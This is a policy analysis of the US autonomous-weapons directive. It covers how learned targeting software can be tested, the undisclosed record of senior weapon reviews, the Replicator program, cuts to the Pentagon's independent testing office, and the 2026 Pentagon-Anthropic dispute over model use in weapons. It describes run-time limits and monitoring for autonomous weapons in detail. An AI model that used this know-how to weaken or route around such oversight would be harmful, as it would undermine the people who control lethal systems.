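But run-time assurance can't check whether the vehicle below is a tank. An instrument can measure altitude, and the rule about it fits on one line. The Army needs a neural network to recognize tanks because nobody has a short, reliable rule for telling a tank from a bus in any light and from any angle. Simple rules can catch only the cruder mistakes. For example, a laser that measures length could stop the munition from attacking anything shorter than six meters, which would protect people and most cars but not buses. The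 smooth blending that works for steering also doesn't help with the decision to dive, because there is no halfway point between attacking and not attacking.

### How Pentagon guidance fills in the directive

The Air Force's testing tradition developed around hardware. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) traces it to 1951, when the service put its aircraft and missile testing under one center, partly to reduce accidents. The Pentagon has published most of its detailed guidance on testing AI-enabled weapons since that study and the directive came out.

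The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Among the reasons it gives are that a model's outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Systems also change quickly during development. Together, these factors make it hard to generalize from any particular test, just as a bound established in clear weather may not hold in fog.

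The guidebook treats older AI, in which programmers write the rules, as ordinary software that poses no special problem for testers. Patriot's missile criteria would fall into that group. The guidebook is more precise on this point than the directive's glossary.

Its remedies include involving test teams from the start of development and using *formal methods*, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. The proof behind Guardrails covers every possible path of the simplified aircraft, but not of the real one.

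| The directive's words | Guidance | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" testing | Department of Defense manual, December 2024 | Measures of how far test data differ from training data and how closely they match real operations |
| "Robust" AI | The same manual | Deliberate attacks on the AI and its data |
| "Sufficient confidence" | Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Early involvement of testers, and proofs alongside physical tests |
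| Weapons that stop when they can't keep to limits | Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Run-time assurance |
| Use "consistent with" testing | The same guidebook | Certification for one task at a time |

Certification by task is probably the most useful idea in the table for officials who approve weapons. Testers certify a system only for the tasks it has shown it can do. The armored-vehicle munition might be certified first for deserts in daylight and later for fog. The guidebook concedes that writing realistic scenarios takes time and that judging the results can be subjective.

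However, troops don't always use a weapon for its original task. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews worked out how to use against moving vehicles. People still chose the bomb's targets and could judge whether the new method was working. If troops moved a learned munition from deserts to towns, the network would have to operate on its own in streets it had never been trained on.

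The guidance has some large gaps. DOT&E's manual does not cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train the X-62A's dogfighting agents, and the February 2025 guidebook defers fuller treatment of it to a later edition. The guidebooks are also only advisory, so a program can skip run-time assurance without breaking a rule.

### Giving the tests less to prove

Trials will not prove that a network can recognize tanks correctly in every place, in every kind of weather and against every trick. That does not by itself make learned weapons untestable or the directive impossible to satisfy, because a weapon's safety also depends on where people send it and what else is built into it. Those choices change how good the network has to be.

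Suppose officials will accept no more than one wrong attack in 20 missions, and the armored-vehicle munition flies over 1,000 civilian vehicles on each mission. The network may then mistake a civilian vehicle for a target no more than once in 20,000 times. Showing this takes about 60,000 error-free trials. If commanders restrict the munition to a stretch of front line with only 20 civilian vehicles, the acceptable error rate rises to 1 in 400 and the number of trials falls to 1,200. If the six-meter rule then excludes 15 of those 20 vehicles, the acceptable rate rises to 1 in 100, and 300 error-free trials are enough.

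| Limits on the munition | Civilian vehicles exposed | Acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Restricted area | 20 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |
| Restricted area and length check | 5 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Some of the burden has moved from the network to a boundary and a length measurement, which engineers can check much more easily. But this helps less than it seems to. The five remaining vehicles are buses and trucks, which most resemble armored vehicles, so all 300 trials must use buses and trucks. The estimate of 20 vehicles could be badly wrong if refugees started using the road. Jamming could also make the munition miscalculate its position, and the boundary would then no longer protect anyone.

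Tighter limits also reduce what a commander gains from a weapon that can recognize targets by itself. In an area with no civilians, a much simpler weapon might be enough. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems describes defining the safety boundary for run-time assurance, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. The supervisor is also one more piece of software to test.

Monitoring a system after fielding can catch some problems that testing missed, but slowly. If a change of season raised the network's error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, troops would need 59 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, and someone would have to find out what each munition had hit. Monitoring the incoming pictures is quicker, because software can flag that they have started to look different from the training data before anyone is hurt. The guidebook also recommends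 plotting failures over time to predict how a system will improve, but it warns that most statistical models of this kind ignore changes in the environment. A curve based on tests in Nevada would therefore be a poor predictor of performance in a European winter.

The directive's clauses on limits and monitoring already require some of these protections, but they don't require a separate, simpler system to enforce the limits. A weapons program could let the learned software that picks targets also check whether conditions are still safe for an attack, and that check would be as hard to test as the rest of the software's behavior.

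## The record of senior reviews since 2012

Senior officials could make up for some of what testing misses, for instance by approving the armored-vehicle munition for use only in deserts. There is no public record of them doing so. In 2019 and 2022, officials said no weapon had gone through the senior review. Since January 2023, they have declined to discuss any weapon's review.

### From "none" to no comment

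In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). As Breaking Defense noted, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did. Later that month the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and that "therefore" none had gone through the review. This seems to be a deduction rather than a finding from Pentagon files, but it is consistent with the spokesperson's statement.

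Three years later, Michael Horowitz, whose office was about to rewrite the directive, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS the same year that no Pentagon organization "has even tried". The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted in November that, ten years after creating the review, the department was reportedly still writing a handbook to guide it.

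When the Pentagon reissued the directive, it stopped saying plainly whether any weapon had gone through senior review. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, an official told campaign groups that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see which ones needed review, but declined to comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch reported. Horowitz gave much the same answer that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, and a spokesperson repeated it by email in September. When DefenseScoop asked whether this silence was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason for the silence.

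In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI went further, telling DefenseScoop at a technology conference that "we have started that process" and that the details were "not unclassified". This is the closest thing to a public confirmation that a review has begun, but the expert could have meant examining a particular weapon or only setting up the new working group. The mention of classification makes a particular weapon more likely, since the directive had already publicly announced the group.

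Little has become public since then. In the Associated Press story *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service had written that the United States had no such weapons in its inventory. By March 2026 it wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed them. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the military had authorized an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also knew of no Pentagon statement denying that it had.

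### Replicator

In August 2023, seven months after approving the new directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The aim was to offset China's advantage in numbers with "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many of them. Replicator was the program most likely to send several weapons to the senior officials at once. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, the United States needs fully autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, to defend Taiwan because jamming could make communication with them impossible.

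Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. That was fair, since her examples included sensors and supply robots, and the directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon has confirmed a few of the systems it chose, including the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600. Both are apparently semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need senior review. Replicator's second phase, which began in 2024, focuses on defense against small drones, and such weapons often qualify for the exemption for supervised defense of bases.

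The schedule also favored weapons that didn't need review. The steering group in charge surveyed systems that the services already had under way, according to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the work. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and Sherman, reports that Hicks approved the first group of systems less than four months after the announcement. A new weapon that chose its own targets would have had to get through both approvals, and the tests between them, by August 2025. A manager trying to meet that deadline would have had good reason to choose something else, although no public document shows that anyone did so for that reason.

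Replicator's software is harder to classify. According to the Congressional Research Service, an official said the second group of selections would probably focus on software that lets systems work together "to create lethal effects". Suppose an operator assigns ten drones to ten trucks and the enemy shoots down three of the drones. If the software divides the same ten trucks among the seven survivors, the operator has still selected every target. If it sends one of them after an eleventh truck that a camera has just spotted, the drones have selected a target themselves, and the group is probably an autonomous weapon, even though the aircraft are the same. The Pentagon has released the names of some drones and the number of companies working on the software (seven), but these don't show whether the software can select new targets.

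Replicator's leaders also had unusual power over the reviews. Hicks chaired the steering group with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Christopher Grady. Any autonomous weapon that needed the senior review would have required Grady's signature twice, and Hicks could have waived the review. Hicks and Sherman described the Deputy Secretary's role as removing "policy, organizational, and process barriers". None of this shows that any weapon got an easier review. Two under secretaries would still have had to sign at each stage, and Hicks had reason to want the directive to work because she had just approved it. But the two leaders most committed to fielding these systems quickly were hardly detached reviewers of them, and the directive does not address that conflict.

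The Pentagon has not published whether any Replicator weapon went through the senior review, which exemptions the services claimed, or whether Hicks granted a waiver. Hicks and Sherman write that leaders decided never to make some details public because of Chinese spying and industrial theft. They describe dozens of briefings to Congress, but some members complained that information was hard to get, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2026, the service still listed Replicator's consistency with the directive as an open issue for Congress. A former defense official said the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, by the summer of 2025.

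There is a good argument for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew which drones chose their own targets, and how, could design decoys for them. The argument is much weaker for the number of reviews, approvals and refusals. The Pentagon gave such a count in 2019, when the number was zero, and a total of two or five seems unlikely to help an enemy design decoys.

### What Congress has required

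Congress has added a reporting duty to each of three successive defense authorization acts (NDAAs). The reports and notices go to the defense committees.

| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act, section 251 | Changes to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, refused, under review or excused from review by a waiver | Every year, from 2025 to 2029 |
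| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Each waiver, with its reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The annual report is the most useful of these for judging the review. It must give the dates of approvals and waivers and name weapons that officials did not approve, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* extended the lists of waivers, pending reviews and refusals to cover legal reviews. This could matter a great deal, because weapons exempt from senior review still need a legal review. A lethal autonomous weapon that failed legal review before reaching the senior officials should now appear on the list of refusals.

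The Pentagon can comply with these laws and still reveal little about how the reviews work. Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA lets the Secretary of Defense decide which periods the first report covers, so it need not go back to 2012. The act requires names and dates, but not test results, the limits officials placed on a weapon, or the changes they demanded. If officials approved the radar-hunting munition only for deserts, its entry could be the same as that of one they approved for use anywhere. A weapon that a service classed as exempt would not be on the list of approvals, because the senior officials never considered it. The report also would not have to mention a proposal that a service dropped before review.

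The report must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish it. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and does not appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement in March 2026 but did not mention anything the Pentagon had reported. Replicator's two years ended four months before the first deadline and before Congress required notice of individual waivers. If Hicks waived a review in 2024, Congress had no right under these laws to hear of it until the end of 2025.

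A Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Why the record is so thin

The simplest explanation is that few weapons needed the review. The autonomous weapons that the United States has used for decades, such as Phalanx, are mostly defensive and exempt. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced new projects were still experiments in early 2023. It named the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships. The directive doesn't require approval for experiments.

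This explains the first ten years well, but it has become less convincing as weapons have come closer to the threshold. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that might eventually cross it. Even without any reviews taking place, the threshold may also have affected how the services use weapons, since a program office can avoid two rounds of senior approval by keeping an operator in charge of each target. The Altius reportedly works that way, though there may be other reasons, including the limits of the technology and what commanders are willing to trust.

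The rule, or what people believed about it, may also have discouraged the services from proposing weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorize an engagement. Allen, writing for CSIS, called this "simply wrong" and pointed out that the directive allows such defensive weapons and exempts them from the senior review. The 2023 rewrite did not end the confusion. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, blamed myths about the directive for holding back the department's use of autonomy through "fear of bureaucratic constraints".

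Allen saw the lack of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof that the review was rigorous. But there would also have been no attempts if nobody had wanted such a weapon, and the services had other reasons for reluctance. Hicks and Sherman recall that Robert Gates, as defense secretary, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in their future. The Navy later turned a planned carrier-based strike drone into a refueling tanker, which many attribute to cultural resistance, though Hicks and Sherman say the decision may have been wise. The directive can't explain the Air Force's reluctance, because people fly Predators and Reapers by remote control and Gates left office before the directive existed.

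Discouraging weapons through misunderstanding would be a poor safety control anyway, because it would affect good and bad weapons alike. Pelini's mistake concerned defenses against drones, which are among the easier autonomous weapons to justify.

The third possibility is that reviews take place in secret. The change from "none" to "no comment" is consistent with this, as is the expert's remark in August 2023. But the refusal to comment, which began with the new directive, is weak evidence by itself, because a department that expected to keep later reviews secret would have reason to stop answering before the first one. If officials kept answering "none" until a review began, the change in their answer would reveal it.

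These explanations probably apply to different periods. From 2012 to 2022, the lack of suitable weapons and the confusion about the rules can explain why no reviews are on record, and there is no sign of secret reviews. After January 2023, at least one review had probably begun, if the expert's statement was imprecise but true.

### Whether the review has stopped or changed a weapon

If no weapon went through the senior review in its first decade, as the statements from 2019 and 2022 indicate, the review can't have led to a rejection, another test or limits on where commanders could use a weapon. This conclusion is fairly firm, though it depends on officials having told the truth. They had little reason to hide a refusal, which would have been good evidence that the policy worked.

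Outsiders can't tell whether senior officials have considered any weapons since then, how many, or whether they approved them all, so neither critics who call the review a rubber stamp nor supporters who say it works have public evidence for their view. In a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said it was "tough for me to imagine" weapons that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, surviving the Pentagon's review. Few people know the checklist better, but he was predicting how the review would treat a kind of weapon that, by his account, the Pentagon was not trying to build.

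If the lists in the annual reports and the classified annex were empty, that would rule out secret reviews. But they could be empty either because few weapons needed review or because the services were afraid to propose them. To find out which, Congress would need to know which weapons the services had declared exempt, and why. It could ask its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the written records of exemptions that the directive calls for. The Congressional Research Service similarly suggests that Congress could ask the GAO to examine Replicator in general.

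Even a refusal would mean little without the reason for it. If officials rejected the armored-vehicle munition because it attacked buses in fog, that would be direct evidence that the review can deal with learned behavior, but the entry in the report could look the same if they rejected it because a commander no longer wanted it.

The most useful changes may never appear in the annual report. If the working group warned a service that its plan would have trouble in review, the service could add an operator, shrink the area of use or plan more tests before submitting anything. The weapon would be safer, but the report would show an ordinary approval, or nothing if the operator now chose each target.

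## Cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office

The senior officials who approve a weapon depend on other people's test results. For the largest programs, and others it selects, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether those results are good enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office's civilian posts, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Its duties under the directive have not changed.

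### Why Congress created the office

Congress set up DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

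DOT&E's schedule and budget don't depend on a weapon doing well in tests, as a program manager's do. The president nominates its director and the Senate confirms them, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. According to HigherGov's summary of the office's budget, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a major program can't go beyond low-rate production (the first small batches) until the office has finished its evaluation.

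The services still run the trials. DOT&E reviews their plans beforehand and judges the results afterwards. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 test plans and refused one, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office often attached conditions to its approval, commonly because a plan didn't test every intended capability or left out arctic and tropical environments. Leaving out environments is especially a problem for weapons that use machine learning.

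The office judges systems more harshly than its record on plans suggests. In fiscal 2025 it had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. Over the previous nine years it found 89 of 167 effective, or 53 percent. The drop may be chance, since 11 is a small number, but even over the longer period nearly half the systems it judged fell short in some way.

DOT&E is independent of the people who build weapons, but much less independent of the Secretary of Defense, who proposes its budget and can cut its staff.

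### The 2025 staff cuts

In a two-page memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He gave the Pentagon seven days to send layoff notices and end contractor support. He also put the office's senior leaders on leave and named Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. Quade was still doing so in March 2026, when he signed the annual report.

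The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian positions before the memo, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the table of authorized positions by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. A third count, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), put the actual staff at 94, including 82 civilians. GAO's table also shows that the office later regained some positions:

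| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The land warfare unit, which would presumably oversee something like the armored-vehicle munition, has recovered least.

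The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the cuts, the list had about four programs for each position in the four warfare units. That rose to about 15 in the summer of 2025, before the office shortened the list, and was about six in January 2026. These figures are rough because they leave out military staff and the contractors who used to help.

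Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that employees told GAO the office had dropped some programs because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, or because it had decided they no longer needed oversight. Only the last reason clearly means less scrutiny for a weapon that still exists.

In GAO findings that Warren and Norcross cite, the remaining staff said the cuts had forced some of them to take on programs in fields they didn't know. They said they lacked access for about two months to the central store of test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, manages for the Pentagon. They also had less access to the secure rooms they need for classified work. GAO found that losing senior civilians had weakened the office's standing with the military leaders of weapons programs.

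### Objections in Congress

According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the Pentagon told Warren in August 2025 that the cuts followed a "comprehensive internal review" but supplied no study. It also said that 251 programs were on the oversight list. Two days later, 94 of them, worth at least $74.5 billion by the lawmakers' estimate, were gone from the testing office's website.

According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the lawmakers also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for putting Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defense project, on the list. The public evidence doesn't establish whether they were. Golden Dome was still on the list on 30 September 2025, so if the cuts were meant to free it from oversight, they hadn't done so by then.

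Congress responded with Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. It requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, but doesn't set an amount. According to Warren and Norcross, by May 2026 the Pentagon had still not delivered the analysis of the cuts that Congress had required.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has archived copies. Defense News reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that Warren and Norcross had called for the Pentagon to restore them. The Pentagon doesn't discuss individual senior reviews of autonomous weapons, so an unclassified test report may be the only official account of how well such a weapon works.

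### The fiscal 2027 budget

In his memo, Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year, most of the $348.7 million the office's account received in fiscal 2025. The savings did not appear in the next budget. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $318.1 million in regular funding and $98 million in one-time money, according to the Department of Defense. Congress appropriated $336.1 million in regular funding, but the office got none of the one-time money.

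The large cut came in the request for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association described the proposal as a cut of two-thirds, and the figures in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) bear that out:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | $151.5 million | $101.4 million | −33% |
| Live-fire testing | $108.1 million | $11.0 million | −90% |
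| Test activities and analyses | $76.5 million | $0 | −100% |
| **Total** | **$336.1 million** | **$112.4 million** | **−67%** |

The R-1 lists amounts without reasons, so some of this work may move to other accounts. Among the lines that would keep some funding, live-fire testing has the steepest cut. It examines how well weapons destroy targets and how well crews and vehicles survive hits, which has little to do with whether a drone attacks the wrong vehicle. The operational testing line matters more for the directive and would lose a third of its funding.

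Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to increase total funding for research, development and testing from $210 billion in fiscal 2026 to $344 billion in fiscal 2027. DOT&E's share of that funding would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to about 3 cents.

Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was then a draft awaiting the committee's markup. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total $25 million below the president's request of $1.07 trillion. It lists drones, munitions and missile defense among the areas that would get more money than in the regular request. The list does not include testing, but it is not meant to be complete.

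### Who should judge the tests

The Pentagon argues that much of the office's work was unnecessary and slowed fielding. Hegseth wrote that the internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The services already test their own weapons, as the directive requires, so having a second group check the same tests can look like duplication.

Quade's annual report makes a better argument for change. Companies, program offices and operational testers often test a weapon separately, one after another. If they planned tests together and shared the data, they could avoid repeating work and find faults earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. GAO has also criticized Pentagon policies for not bringing testers in early enough.

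This is a good reason to reorganize testing, but not to cut testing staff. To influence a weapon's requirements, DOT&E staff have to be involved when the program office writes them, perhaps years before the trials. That takes more staff time per program, and DOT&E now has less of it.

Critics reply that the people who build a weapon should not be the only ones to judge it. If the armored-vehicle munition made no mistakes in its 300 trials, most of them in clear daylight, a program manager might be tempted to stop testing. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule is more likely to ask how it performs in fog. The services' own operational test agencies are separate from program offices, but they answer to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon.

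Independent testing doesn't ensure that faults get fixed, because someone else has to decide to act on the findings. DOT&E had existed for nearly 20 years by the time of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, yet the Army hadn't corrected a problem that operational testing had already found. The services would still find many faults without DOT&E, but Congress and senior officials would be less likely to hear about faults that a service preferred not to fix.

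### Duties the office still has

The Department of Defense's directive gives DOT&E several duties. All of them remain in force, but the cuts affect some much more than others.

| Duty under the directive | What remains | What the cuts put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing standards for realistic operational tests | The manuals the office published in 2024 | Updating them, for example to cover reinforcement learning |
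| Approving test plans | Approval for major programs and others on the list | Reviewers who know the field |
| Judging whether failures have been minimized | Evaluations of weapons on the list | The same expertise, and time for each program |
| Setting standards for collecting data after fielding | The 2024 manuals | Help from contractors who manage and analyze data |
| Directing tests of changed software | The power to order them | Staff to notice that a change needs a test |

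Written standards remain fairly usable after layoffs, because the services can follow a manual even if the people who wrote it have left. Monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings is also less vulnerable to the cuts, because the services and the under secretary for research and engineering share that duty.

The clauses on changed software are the most vulnerable to the cuts, because some retests happen only if the office orders them. Weapons that use machine learning would quickly add to this work. If ten of them received a retrained network every month, the office would have to consider 120 new versions a year, more than all the test plans it approved in fiscal 2025. It wouldn't need a separate plan for each version, but someone would have to decide which ones could skip a test.

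That decision requires people who understand machine learning. The annual report acknowledges that testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems. The office plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testing workforce lost in the recent cuts, though the study would have been more useful before the layoffs.

The office's oversight also misses many weapons that are most likely to become autonomous. Its September 2025 oversight list included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft but not the Switchblade 600 or the Altius-600, two of the drones the Pentagon chose for Replicator. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, a faster way to develop and buy weapons. Staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid operational testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider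 whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

The directive sets no minimum number of weapons for the list. The office could therefore leave a cheap autonomous drone off the list without breaking any rule, and the service that wanted the drone would then judge its own tests.

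## The 2026 dispute over AI companies' models in autonomous weapons

The Pentagon buys its most capable general-purpose AI models from private companies, and in 2026 it disagreed with one of them, the American company Anthropic, over whether a supplier may forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons. The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The service noted in April 2026 that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future use.

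### The "any lawful use" policy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent military leaders the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, as Defense One (2026) explained.

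The policy didn't suspend the directive, so a military service that put a model in a weapon would still have to test it. But "lawful" is a less strict standard than "allowed by Pentagon policy", because the directive is a department rule and Congress has not passed a law on how reliable the department's AI models must be. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, a company with a plain "any lawful use" contract would already have agreed to whatever the new version allowed.

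### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

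Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he objected that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

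Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest. He called the last two threats contradictory, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to apply the label. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

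The Pentagon's reasons went beyond the contract wording. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

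### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged both on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A procurement statute with a narrower definition of supply-chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **First ruling** | 26 March: temporarily blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
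| **Main ruling** | 27 August: set the label aside | 25 September: upheld the label, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" and found it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), but it could not punish the company for refusing its terms.

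The appeals court majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber".

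Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law requires deception because it lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage." She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. The Washington majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three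 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

### What OpenAI's contract promises

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it published the clauses it considered relevant, which cite the directive by number and date.

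One of the company's stated "red lines" was no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control. Unless another rule requires human control, the clause would therefore let a model direct any autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy permits.

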